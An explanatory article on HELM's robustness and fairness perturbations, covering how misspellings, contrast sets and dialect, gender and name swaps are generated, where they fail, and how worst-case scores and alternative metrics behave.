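# HELM's robustness and fairness perturbations: how language models are tested on altered questions

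## What the altered questions test, and where HELM uses them

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022 to compare language models under the same conditions. In part of the benchmark, HELM's software changes the spelling or dialect of a test question, or the people it mentions, and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

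The correct answer to "Is the Eiffel Tower taller than the Washington Monument?" is yes. A hurried typist might send "is the eiffel tower taller than teh washington monument?", which means the same, so a reliable model should still answer yes. Replacing "taller" with "shorter" in the original question changes the correct answer to no, and a reliable model should change its answer too. Accuracy on the original question alone cannot distinguish a model that compared the two heights from one that tends to say yes when a famous building comes first.

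In HELM, a scenario is a task together with its dataset, and an instance is a single test item with its input and correct answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 16 core scenarios, all in English. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT, several generations behind those in use now. Each scenario could receive seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The robustness and fairness scores come from the altered questions. Every model saw the same prompts, normally with five worked examples before the test question, and answered up to 1,000 instances per scenario. Because the choice of worked examples can change the scores, the team repeated the runs three times with different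 examples.

Earlier benchmarks mostly reported accuracy and left concerns such as toxicity to separate datasets. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure all seven metrics on the same scenarios to show the trade-offs between them. Rewriting the questions suits that aim because it lets a dataset built to measure accuracy also test robustness or fairness.

### Answers that should hold, and answers that should change

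A perturbation is an automatic or hand-written change to an instance, made to see how it affects the model's answer. The misspelled Eiffel Tower question tests invariance, which means that an answer stays correct when the input changes but its meaning does not. HELM's core recipe tests invariance with mild changes: lowercasing, contractions, common misspellings and extra spaces. The software also includes synonym substitution and keyboard typos, but the core recipe doesn't use them.

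The "shorter" question tests equivariance, the property that an answer changes as it should when the input's meaning changes. HELM tests this with contrast sets, which are instances that people have edited by hand so that the correct answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In the IMDB scenario, the model must judge whether a reviewer liked a film. In one review, "I felt quite sick by the end" became "I felt quite happy by the end", which, along with one other small edit, changed the correct label from negative to positive. A model that ignored the word "taller" and chose the more famous option would pass the typo test and could get the original question right by luck, but it would then get the "shorter" question wrong.

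In HELM, counterfactual fairness means that a model stays correct when words marking someone's social group change. For example, "My grandfather had six eggs and broke two. How many does he have left?" becomes a question about a grandmother, and the answer is still four. The test works like the typo test, but with different words in the substitution list. If the correct answer contains a word on the list, the software swaps it there too, so a model does not lose credit for writing "she" where the original answer had "he".

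Some of these swaps concern the speaker, the person who produced the text. HELM replaces words of Standard American English (SAE) with counterparts from African American English (AAE) and changes nothing else in the question. Other swaps concern the subject, the person whom the text mentions. They change gender terms and pronouns, or replace first and last names statistically associated with one race or gender with names associated with another. The distinction matters because different people are harmed. If a comment filter misclassifies AAE, it harms the person writing the comment, but if it misclassifies comments about people with certain names, it harms those people, who may never have used the site.

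### Why rewriting, and what it cannot reach

Liang and colleagues treat a model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns a completion with its probabilities. Only 10 of the 30 models were open for anyone to download. Another 17 were behind a commercial interface or similar restriction, and the owners of the other three gave the team private access. Testing a model with rewritten questions only requires being able to prompt it, while a test that needed its internal workings or training data would have excluded most of the models.

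A swap also doesn't need demographic labels, which few datasets have, because it writes the group into the text. Many fairness measures rely on a record of who belongs to which group. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists causal measures among those that cannot be applied directly when that record is incomplete.

The price is that these tests are local. They examine a model's behavior close to each existing instance and leave three larger matters out:

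- Distribution shift, where a model meets texts from a different source, period or population than the ones it learned from. Testing for it takes datasets with marked subpopulations and some knowledge of the training data.
- Adaptive adversarial attack, where someone tries change after change, watches the responses and keeps whatever does the most damage. HELM already took about 17.4 million queries without any such search. Its misspellings imitate accidents, and a model that copes with them may still be easy to attack on purpose.
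- Differences between groups' real texts. A question with a few AAE words in it is still, in its grammar and its topic, the question that the original writer asked.

Liang and colleagues concede that swaps miss unfairness when groups' texts differ in more complex ways, and they measure performance disparities separately. A performance disparity is a difference in accuracy between unaltered texts by or about different groups. Measuring it requires group labels, and good ones are scarce. In TwitterAAE, one of the datasets HELM uses for this purpose, the labels are inferred. The dataset's creators assigned a tweet to a group when a statistical model put the probability above 80 percent, based on the tweet's words and the census area it came from. The swaps avoid this guesswork, but the text they produce is artificial. HELM reports both kinds of measurement, which seems better than either alone.

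### Which scenarios get altered questions

Meaning-preserving changes and group swaps apply to 14 of the 16 core scenarios. Contrast sets apply to two.

| Task | Core scenarios | Meaning-preserving changes | Dialect, race and gender swaps | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | All nine | All nine | BoolQ only |
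| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular and TREC versions) | Both | Both | None |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miscellaneous classification | RAFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | No | No | No |

HELM reports no perturbation scores for summarization because there is no uniform rule for how the right answer should change. The answer to a yes/no question stays the same however many typos are added. But if the software misspells words throughout a news article, or puts some of them into AAE, it is unclear whether a good summary should keep those words or restore the standard ones. HELM's accuracy measure for summaries counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference text, so the score would depend on which version of the words the reference used. Liang and colleagues doubted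 that such a score would be valid and left it out, along with perturbation scores for other long generated text.

That was probably the right decision for a measure based on word overlap, but it means a model could write worse summaries of articles about women than of articles about men without lowering its fairness score on HELM.

Contrast sets are scarce because they take a lot of labor to make. Three annotators spent roughly 70 hours on the IMDB edits, 488 of which form the test set. The BoolQ collection has 339 edited examples grouped around 70 originals, and HELM keeps only those that change the correct answer. Automation is hard because, as Gardner and colleagues observe, a program that could reliably change a question's correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task itself. HELM's evidence on equivariance therefore comes from only these two scenarios, each of which has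 two possible answers.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of this predates HELM. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software engineering the practice of testing a program by its responses to chosen inputs. Its invariance tests make a change that should not matter and count how often the prediction changes. Three commercial sentiment systems failed on 5.6 to 10.4 percent of cases when the test swapped two neighboring letters in tweets addressed to airlines. CheckList's directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both kinds of test can run without correct answers, because they compare one prediction with another. HELM instead checks every version against the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer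 before and after a typo passes CheckList's invariance test but fails HELM's.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) gathered 117 text transformations into one library by offering co-authorship to researchers who contributed working code. HELM's implementation draws heavily on that library. Contrast sets are meant to detect when a model scores well by learning the habits of the people who wrote the test questions. On IMDB, Gardner and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the original reviews to 84.2 percent on the edited ones. Human accuracy hardly changed, so the edited reviews were probably not just harder to read.

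The fairness tests have a different ancestry. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. They wrote this as

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $d$ is how far apart two people are for the task at hand, $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible outcomes for person $x$, and $D$ is the distance between two such sets. The difficulty lies in $d$, which a regulator or society at large has to supply. HELM's swaps in effect assume a value for it: two questions that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a dialect word are at distance zero.

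Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the term its causal meaning. A decision is fair to a person, on their account, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

This must hold for every outcome $y$ and every alternative group $a'$. Here $a$ is the person's actual group, $x$ is whatever else one can observe about the person, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the same person would have received as a member of group $a'$. To calculate the right-hand side, one uses what is known about the person to infer the background factors, meaning those that none of the observed facts cause. One then sets the group to $a'$, recalculates everything that group membership influences, and makes the prediction again.

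HELM leaves out that recalculation. Kusner and colleagues show why it matters with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets premiums by car color alone therefore overcharges that group, even without considering race. Changing only the race entered on the application form would not change the premium. In the causal version of the test, changing a driver's race can also change the color of the car, and with it the premium, so the test can detect the unfair pricing.

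When HELM's word swap changes "he" to "she" in a passage about someone's life, the job, the school and the sport stay the same, even where gender helped to determine them. A model could therefore pass by ignoring every name and pronoun and relying entirely on those other details. Not using the protected attribute is known as fairness through unawareness, and Kusner and colleagues find it inadequate for this reason.

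HELM is stricter than the causal definition in one respect, because it gives credit only for correct answers. The causal definition doesn't require accuracy, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would satisfy it. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal definition is basically equivalent to requiring the same distribution of predictions for each group, which doesn't require accuracy either.

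It is also hard to see how a general benchmark could have used the full causal version, because someone would have to specify how gender or race shapes the contents of each encyclopedia passage and film review. Before that, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, they would have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real one. Swapping words from a list makes these choices by default, since the nearest world is then the one in which only the listed words differ.

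## How the altered questions are made

HELM's software makes its misspelled and group-swapped questions automatically, from word lists and a few simple rules. Only the contrast sets needed human writers.

### The core robustness recipe

Liang and colleagues make one altered copy of each instance by applying four changes in order:

1. Put all the text into lowercase.
2. Replace listed phrases with their contractions, so that "it is" becomes "it's".
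3. Go through the words one by one and, with probability 0.1, replace each with a common misspelling if the list has one for it.
4. Replace each space with one, two or three spaces, chosen at random.

The misspellings come from a Wikipedia list that matches wrong spellings to right ones. The team inverted it so that the software can look up a correct word and find a common misspelling. Each word with an entry has a 0.1 chance of being misspelled, and words without one are never misspelled, so the overall rate is below one in ten. If 10 words of a 20-word question have an entry, the expected number of misspellings is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the chance of none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Many short questions therefore probably reach the model with odd spacing and no capitals but no misspellings.

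Liang and colleagues combined the four changes to limit the number of queries. The combined version adds one query per instance, while testing each change separately would add four and testing every combination would add 15. But when a model gets the original right and the altered copy wrong, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Lowercasing can remove information, since "Turkey" becomes "turkey" and "US" becomes "us". Extra spaces remove nothing that a person would miss, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber* that an edit can change the tokens without changing the meaning. A developer would need to know which of these problems a model has before trying to fix it.

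It is also unclear how many spaces the perturbation puts between words. Liang and colleagues give a range of one to three, but *Perturbations*, the software's documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives zero to three, which can merge words. If all four numbers were equally likely, about a quarter of the gaps between words would disappear. That would be a much harsher test, so anyone rerunning it should check which range their copy of the code uses.

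### What the library offers beyond the recipe

The library contains several other changes for English text, and a user can also run each part of the core recipe separately.

| Change | What the software does | Setting | In the core recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing | Removes capitals | None | Yes |
| Contractions | "She is" becomes "She's" | None | Yes |
| Common misspellings | "available" becomes "availible" | Probability per word (0.1 in the recipe) | Yes |
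| Random spaces | Varies the gaps between words | Maximum number of spaces (3 in the recipe) | Yes |
| Expansions | "She's" becomes "She is" | None | No |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces letters with neighboring keys | Probability per letter | No |
| Synonyms | Replaces words with synonyms from WordNet | Probability per word | No |
| Filler words | Inserts words such as "probably" | Probability of insertion (0.333 by default) | No |
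| Fixed extra spaces | Makes every gap the same width | Number of spaces | No |
| Suffix | Adds a chosen phrase at the end | The phrase | No |
| Translation | Translates the text | Target language | No |

The synonym change, which uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, can easily alter a sentence's meaning. In Stanford CRFM's example, "This was a good movie, would watch again" becomes "This was a dependable movie, would determine again." "Dependable" can replace "good" when describing an investment, but it is faint praise for a film. "Determine" matches "watch" only in the sense of watching to see what happens. If this were an IMDB review, a model that became less sure the reviewer liked the film would be responding to a real change in the text. Keyboard typos can also alter meaning. In another example from the documentation, "their marriage" becomes "theif marriage",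 which looks more like a misspelling of "thief" than of "their".

Tran used a language model to judge whether different kinds of changes preserved meaning in 313 pairs of texts. The model judged that changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to the padding around a text always preserved meaning. Word-level changes did so 74 percent of the time. These include typos as well as synonyms, so it's unclear whether synonyms caused the lower rate, but the result supports HELM's choice of mild changes.

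### The dialect, gender and name swaps

For fairness, the library has five swaps, each with its own word list.

| Swap | Where the words come from | Groups available |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect terms | A published mapping between SAE and AAE words | SAE to AAE |
| Pronouns | A 2022 collection by Lauscher and colleagues | Male, female, neutral |
| Gender terms, such as "grandfather" | Two earlier lists, which the HELM team merged and improved | Male, female, neutral |
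| First names | A list that Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998 | White American and Black American; male and female |
| Last names | A list that Garg and colleagues used in research on stereotypes | Asian, Chinese, Hispanic, Russian, white |

The software can change each listed word with any chosen probability. Liang and colleagues apply the swaps deterministically whenever possible, so a listed word changes every time it appears. The dialect swap runs from Standard American English (SAE) to African American English (AAE), the only pair with a built-in word list. For gender and names, their appendix describes conversions from a source group to a target group, but it doesn't specify the groups for the core runs or which of the five swaps counted toward the fairness scores. If the runs only changed male terms to female ones, for example, questions already about women would stay the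 same, and the test would not measure how a model handles those questions when they are about men.

Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure* explains that the library also has separate settings for altering the test question, the worked examples in the prompt and the reference answer (the correct answer). Liang and colleagues describe altering only the test questions and their reference answers, so the worked examples probably kept their original wording. A model would then read five unaltered examples followed by a question with typos or AAE words. Deployed systems often work like this, because a developer writes the prompt and users write the questions.

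### One question, rewritten

The following question is invented, but every word change in the table appears in HELM's published examples or word lists. The correct answer is "Grandfather". Each ␣ marks an added space.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Harris drove Grandfather to the clinic because he felt ill, but it is already closed. Who felt ill? |
| Robustness, after lowercasing | harris drove grandfather to the clinic because he felt ill, but it is already closed. who felt ill? |
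| After contraction | harris drove grandfather to the clinic because he felt ill, but it's already closed. who felt ill? |
| After misspelling | harris drove grandfather to the clinic because he felt ill, but it's aready closed. who felt ill? |
| After extra spaces | harris ␣drove grandfather to ␣␣the clinic because he ␣felt ill, but it's aready ␣␣closed. who felt ␣ill? |
| Fairness, pronoun swap | Harris drove Grandfather to the clinic because she felt ill, but it is already closed. Who felt ill? |
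| Fairness, gender term swap | Harris drove Grandmother to the clinic because he felt ill, but it is already closed. Who felt ill? |
| Fairness, last name swap | Garcia drove Grandfather to the clinic because he felt ill, but it is already closed. Who felt ill? |

The four robustness changes build on one another, and the model sees only the last of them. The fairness swaps each start again from the original, because the framework applies a single perturbation to an instance and doesn't chain them. (The robustness recipe gets around this by packaging its four changes as one perturbation, named MildMix in the code.)

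The reference answer is still correct in the robustness version and after the last name swap, but it is wrong after either gender swap, so a careful reader's answer would be marked incorrect. After the pronoun swap, "she" can hardly be Grandfather, so the person who felt ill must be Harris, but the reference answer is still "Grandfather". After the gender term swap, "he" can't be Grandmother, so it must again be Harris, but the reference answer has become "Grandmother".

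### Where the substitutions go wrong

The problem with Harris and Grandfather is coreference, meaning which words refer to the same person. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their pronoun swap doesn't model it. The default settings make this worse by swapping in only one direction. "He told her that he was late" becomes "She told her that she was late", which leaves it unclear who was late. The library has a two-way option, off by default, that would produce "She told him that she was late".

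Names are a weak and dated signal of race. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the association between names and groups shifts with culture, immigration and law, and that last names are a poor signal because many people take a spouse's name when they marry. The lists also have no Black category for last names and no Asian or Hispanic category for first names. The list of white last names that HELM uses in its bias measures, also from Garg and colleagues, includes Jackson and Williams, which are common among Black Americans.

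The rarity of some names is another confound. When Caliskan and colleagues reused the 1998 first names in 2017, they dropped some that seldom appeared in a large collection of web text. HELM's default file includes those names. If a model does worse on a question containing one of them, the cause may be the name's unfamiliarity more than the race associated with it.

A name swap can also make a factual question false. Suppose the software turns "In which year did Michael Jackson release Thriller?" into a question about Michael Garcia. The reference answer, 1982, contains no name and stays the same. But Michael Garcia did not release Thriller, and a model that points this out gets no credit. With "Who recorded Thriller?", only the answer contains a name, so if the software applied the same swap to the reference, the correct answer, "Michael Jackson," would be marked wrong. These errors matter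 most when a model has to answer from memory. If the question comes with a source passage and the software changes the name there too, the model can still find the answer in the text.

The dialect swap leaves out differences in grammar. In AAE, "he be working" means he works regularly, while "he working" means he is working now. Replacing single words from a list can't produce this distinction, because the right form depends on whether the original sentence describes a habit or a current activity. A question with AAE vocabulary in SAE grammar may not resemble anything a speaker of either dialect would write.

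Liang and colleagues agree that their word swaps are not a strong simulation of AAE. They reply that deterministic swaps should overestimate any disparity, and that overestimating is better than missing one. This is plausible for the words on the list, since few speakers would choose the AAE form at every opportunity. The argument fails for features off the list. A model might know AAE vocabulary and still misread "he be working", and the swapped questions would then miss a real disparity. A question with no listed word also shows no disparity, because its altered copy is identical to the original. Where a swap breaks the question, as it did with Harris, the test may well overestimate the disparity, but the lost points then have little to do with fairness. A small drop on HELM's fairness swaps is therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups equally, and a large drop is a reason to read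 the altered questions.

### Better ways to write the variants

Rules can convert grammar as well as vocabulary. The paper that published HELM's dialect word list also gives rules for 11 features of AAE, and fluent speakers judged whether the results were acceptable. *Multi-VALUE* extends this approach to 189 linguistic patterns from 50 varieties of English. When 72 annotators checked 92 of its rules, every rule scored above 81 percent for accuracy, and 55 had a perfect score. Like HELM's method, such rules have the main advantage that anyone can apply them to an existing dataset with almost no effort. However, someone still has to decide how many features to put in one sentence, and a passage that follows every rule can still sound unlike any real speaker.

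Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to change the gender, race or age of people mentioned in a text, as described in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They trained it on about 100,000 snippets, each paired with a human rewrite. The model takes a snippet, a chosen word in it and a target group, then changes that word and everything that refers to the same person. For example, changing "he" in "he is Henry's favorite doctor" should give "she is Henry's favorite doctor", with Henry unchanged. A rewriter that did this reliably would avoid the mix-up over who felt ill, because it would change "he" and "Grandfather" together. Qian and colleagues found that their model did better than word-list methods.

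It doesn't keep facts true, though, as they acknowledge. In one of their examples, a passage about Queen Victoria becomes one about King Victor, whose future husband is still Albert. Their main purpose was to produce training data for fairer models, where invented history does little harm. In a benchmark that asks factual questions, it would cause the same problem as the Michael Garcia example.

The most direct way to get realistic dialect is to ask people who speak it. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAE speakers to rewrite more than 1,200 reasoning questions, producing matched pairs in the two dialects. The speakers could change grammar and phrasing as well as words. But the whole collection is only slightly larger than the 1,000 instances HELM allows for a single scenario, and HELM applies its dialect swap to 14 scenarios.

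More recent projects convert text automatically and have speakers check it. *EnDive* (2025), which covers 12 reasoning and language-understanding tasks, used a language model to produce the dialect versions from a few examples, then asked native speakers to assess them. *DialectLLM* (Oh and colleagues, 2026) designed and validated conversion rules with native linguists, and annotators preferred the resulting text in 98.8 percent of comparisons. For a benchmark of HELM's size, automatic conversion with checks by speakers looks like the best compromise, because it costs far less than human rewriting and the checks can catch sentences that no one would say.

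### The state of the software

HELM's library also has Chinese versions of the perturbations. Unlike the English one, the combined robustness recipe for Chinese includes synonyms, with a probability setting of 0.3, alongside typos at 0.05. The typos replace characters with others that sound similar. In the documentation's example, a sentence about wanting to buy a new mobile phone has the word for "mobile phone" (手机, *shǒujī*) replaced with the word for "collect" (收集, *shōují*). The Chinese fairness perturbations swap gender words and personal names, and can also convert Mandarin to Cantonese and simplified characters to traditional ones.

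Stanford is now unlikely to improve these perturbations, because HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the code as time allows, and the code and leaderboards stay available. The volunteers will add no new features to the software and no new evaluations to the leaderboards, but they still welcome notable models and scenarios and fixes for significant bugs. A correction to the space setting might therefore be accepted, while a grammatical dialect converter would probably count as a new feature. The license permits anyone to build one in a separate copy of the code. Older tests may also stop working as outside companies change their interfaces or withdraw models.

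Tran's perturber, an open-source tool from IBM Research, is a newer option for robustness testing. It has 68 perturbations in 11 families. It applies one change at a time, so users can trace a wrong answer to a particular edit, and its rule-based changes give identical output for the same text and settings. Users who want a mixture like HELM's can apply several changes in sequence, but the order affects the result. For example, capitalizing "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives a different string. None of the families is devoted to dialect, gender or names, so the tool could replace HELM's robustness perturbations but not its fairness swaps.

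## How the answers are scored

Once a model has answered a question in its original and altered forms, HELM scores each answer and keeps the lowest score. The average of these lowest scores over all the questions is the worst-case score:

$$\text{worst-case score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\, y_{ij}\big)$$

$n$ is the number of instances, $T_j(x_i)$ is version $j$ of instance $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the correct answer to that version, and $m$ is the scenario's usual score, from 0 to 1. The HELM team writes the correct answer as $y_i$, but the notation also needs the subscript $j$ because a gender swap or a contrast set can change the answer. HELM takes the minimum over the robustness perturbations for the robustness score and over the fairness perturbations for the fairness score.

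The original question always counts as one of the versions. An example configuration from Stanford CRFM also keeps the originals in the evaluation set, but users can turn this off.

Stanford CRFM's *Metrics*, the documentation for the scoring code, doesn't explain how the software treats questions with no listed word, whose altered copies are identical to the originals. This should rarely affect the worst-case score. HELM mostly takes a model's most probable answer, so an identical question should get an identical answer, and the minimum is the same whether or not the copy counts. But if the software dropped the whole instance, the average would cover only questions with a listed word. Counting the copies could also lower the score of a model that sometimes answers identical prompts differently, because each copy would give it another chance to fail.

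### Ten questions, two forms

Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions, each in its original form and in one altered form. It gets eight right in each form but misses a different two each time.

| | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–4 | Questions 5–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | Wrong (0) | Right (1) | Right (1) | 0.8 |
| Altered form | Right (1) | Wrong (0) | Right (1) | 0.8 |
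| Lower score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The model is as accurate on the altered questions as on the originals, but its worst-case score is 60 percent because it gets only six of the ten questions right in both forms. If it had missed the same two questions in both forms, the score would have been 80 percent.

Four of the question-answering scenarios (both versions of NaturalQuestions, NarrativeQA and QuAC) give partial credit through F1, which measures word overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

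$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "New York City" and the model writes "New York", precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. The minimum works as before:

| Reference answer | Answer to original | F1 | Answer to altered question | F1 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | New York City | 1 | New York | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Marie Curie | Curie | 0.67 | Marie Curie | 1 | 0.67 |
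| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.9 | 0.73 |

This model does better on the altered questions, but its worst-case score is lower than either average. Few users would mind the shorter answers, so part of a drop in these scenarios may come from changes in wording that aren't mistakes. When an instance lists several acceptable answers, the software reduces this problem by comparing the model's answer with each and keeping the best match, as Stanford CRFM explains.

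In the regular MS MARCO ranking scenario, the score is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. A typo that moves this passage from first place to second therefore halves the score.

### What follows from taking the minimum

Because the original question is one of the versions, the worst-case score can't exceed standard accuracy. A model with 40 percent accuracy can score at most 40 percent for robustness, even if typos never change its answers. A model with 90 percent accuracy can lose a third of its correct answers to typos and still score 60 percent. Ranking the second model higher makes sense for someone choosing a model for careless typists, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which model is more sensitive to typos. The limit also links the two scores by definition, so a correlation between them across models is weak evidence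 that more accurate models are more stable.

Adding altered versions of a question can lower its worst-case score but never raise it. Suppose a model has 80 percent accuracy, and each altered version independently causes it to miss 4 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. With one altered version, its worst-case score is 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77 percent. With five, it is 0.8 × 0.96⁵, or about 65 percent. The real drop would probably be smaller, since the model is likely to miss the same questions repeatedly. Scores based on different numbers of versions aren't comparable. The robustness test adds one altered copy per question, while a fairness score can use several swaps, so a fairness score below the robustness score doesn't show that a model handles swaps worse than typos. Scores from a HELM rerun that adds the library's keyboard typos as an extra version aren't comparable with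 the published robustness scores either.

Taking the minimum also penalizes guessing. A model that guesses afresh on each version of a yes/no question gets credit only if every guess is right, so its expected score is 0.5², or 25 percent, with one altered version and 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, with three. On a question with four options, a single altered version cuts the expected score from 25 percent to 6.25 percent. A model that always answers "yes" avoids this penalty because its answer never changes. If half the correct answers are "yes", it scores 50 percent however many versions there are, although it is no better at the task than one that guesses.

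### Scoring contrast sets

For contrast sets, HELM uses the same formula, but each edited version has its own correct answer. In a BoolQ example from Stanford CRFM, the passage describes the film *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions later films in the series. The original question is whether it is the last movie, and the answer is no. The edited question is whether it is "the first of multiple movies", and the listed answer is yes.

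A model that always answers "yes" gets the edited question right and the original wrong, so its score for the instance is zero. When every edit reverses the correct answer, a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores zero on every instance. The next table assumes that half the correct answers are "yes" and that each original question has one altered version.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Worst-case score, same meaning | Worst-case score, contrast set |
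|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 64% | 64% |

The zero depends on counting the original. If only the edited questions counted, the model that always answers "yes" would score 50 percent.

A very low contrast-set score can therefore come from giving the same answer every time, so it doesn't by itself show that a model overlooked the edited words. The cause is harder to identify when each original has several edits. With three edits, random guessing has an expected score of 6.25 percent, which is close to the zero that a constant answer would get. The simplest check is to count how often the model answered "yes", which anyone can do because HELM publishes the individual predictions.

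Errors in the edited questions can also lower a model's score. The passage about *The Fate of the Furious* mentions the ninth and tenth films, which suggests that this one is the eighth. A careful reader might therefore say that it is not the first. A model that reasoned this way would get no credit for the instance, even if it answered the original question correctly.

### Other ways to score the same answers

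*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure based on Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. The table shows the results of this measure and several simpler ones for the ten yes/no questions above.

| Measure | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 60% | Applications that need a right answer however the user writes the question |
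| Mean accuracy on altered questions | 80% | Estimating how often people who write this way get a right answer |
| Relative drop in overall accuracy | 0% | Comparing average losses between models of different accuracy |
| Relative drop, averaged over questions | 25%, leaving out two questions | Finding the share of correct answers that a change spoils |
| Consistency | 60% | Testing on questions with no known answer |
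| Cohen's h, signed and absolute | 0 and 0.4 | Separating the net change from the total amount of change |

Mean accuracy is especially useful for fairness, and the HELM team calculates it for each group's versions as well as the worst-case score. Suppose the ten originals were about men and the altered questions about women. Mean accuracy would be the same for both groups, but the fairness score would be 60 percent because four answers depended on gender. A benchmark has to report both figures to show the balance between the groups and the instability of the individual answers.

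The relative drop is 1 minus the altered score divided by the original score. For overall accuracy, that is 1 − 0.8/0.8 = 0. For individual questions, the drop is 1 for questions 3 and 4 and 0 for questions 5 to 10. It is undefined for questions 1 and 2, where the original score is zero. The average over the other eight questions is 2/8, or 25 percent.

Ackerman and colleagues object that leaving out such questions can bias the average. They also point out that the measure is lopsided: a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700 percent, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5 percent. They cite HELM as a benchmark that averages relative drops, but HELM's published formula takes the minimum. With right-or-wrong scoring and one altered version, readers can still calculate the share of correct answers that a change spoiled by dividing the robustness score by standard accuracy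 and subtracting the result from 1. Here, that is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25 percent.

Consistency is the share of questions on which a model's answer stays the same after the question is altered, whether or not it is correct. CheckList's invariance tests are based on the same idea. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, define invariance this way to compare models that disagree. In their example, a moderation model for children's sites might label "This game is a killer" offensive while a model for general social media allows it. Both are invariant if their answers stay the same when "slayer" replaces "killer". IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) also measures whether responses stay consistent under typos and paraphrases.

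On the ten questions, consistency equals the worst-case score only because the model missed no question in both forms. If it had missed the same two questions in both forms, its consistency would have been 100 percent and its worst-case score 80 percent. A model that always answers "yes" is also 100 percent consistent, so consistency alone is a poor measure of quality.

To calculate Cohen's h for a question, let $o$ be the score on the original and $p$ the average score on the altered versions:

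$$h = \frac{2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{o}}{\pi}$$

Dividing by $\pi$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Questions 1 and 2 get +1, questions 3 and 4 get −1, and the rest get 0. The signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.4.

Models sometimes improve on altered questions, as in questions 1 and 2. Ackerman and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrongly answered yes to "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" but correctly answered no when the question was in capitals. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a Mixtral model's accuracy fell only from 39 to 36 percent when the questions were altered. Its signed average was −0.04 and its absolute average was 0.16, which means many changes in opposite directions canceled out.

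Cohen's h also distinguishes occasional failures from constant ones. If a model gets the original right and fails on one of four altered versions, h is about −0.33. If it fails on all four, h is −1. HELM's minimum is zero both times, which suits a user who can't tolerate any failure but doesn't show how common the failures are. Other researchers can calculate these alternatives from the published predictions without querying the models again.

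### How precise the scores are

With 1,000 instances and 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 2.5 points. The estimate of the drop from standard accuracy to the robustness score is more precise, because both figures come from the same questions. If 5 percent of instances go from right to wrong, the standard error of the drop is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), which gives a margin of about 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 3.7 points, which could hide a real effect.

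Contrast sets are much smaller. The BoolQ collection has 70 original questions, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points.

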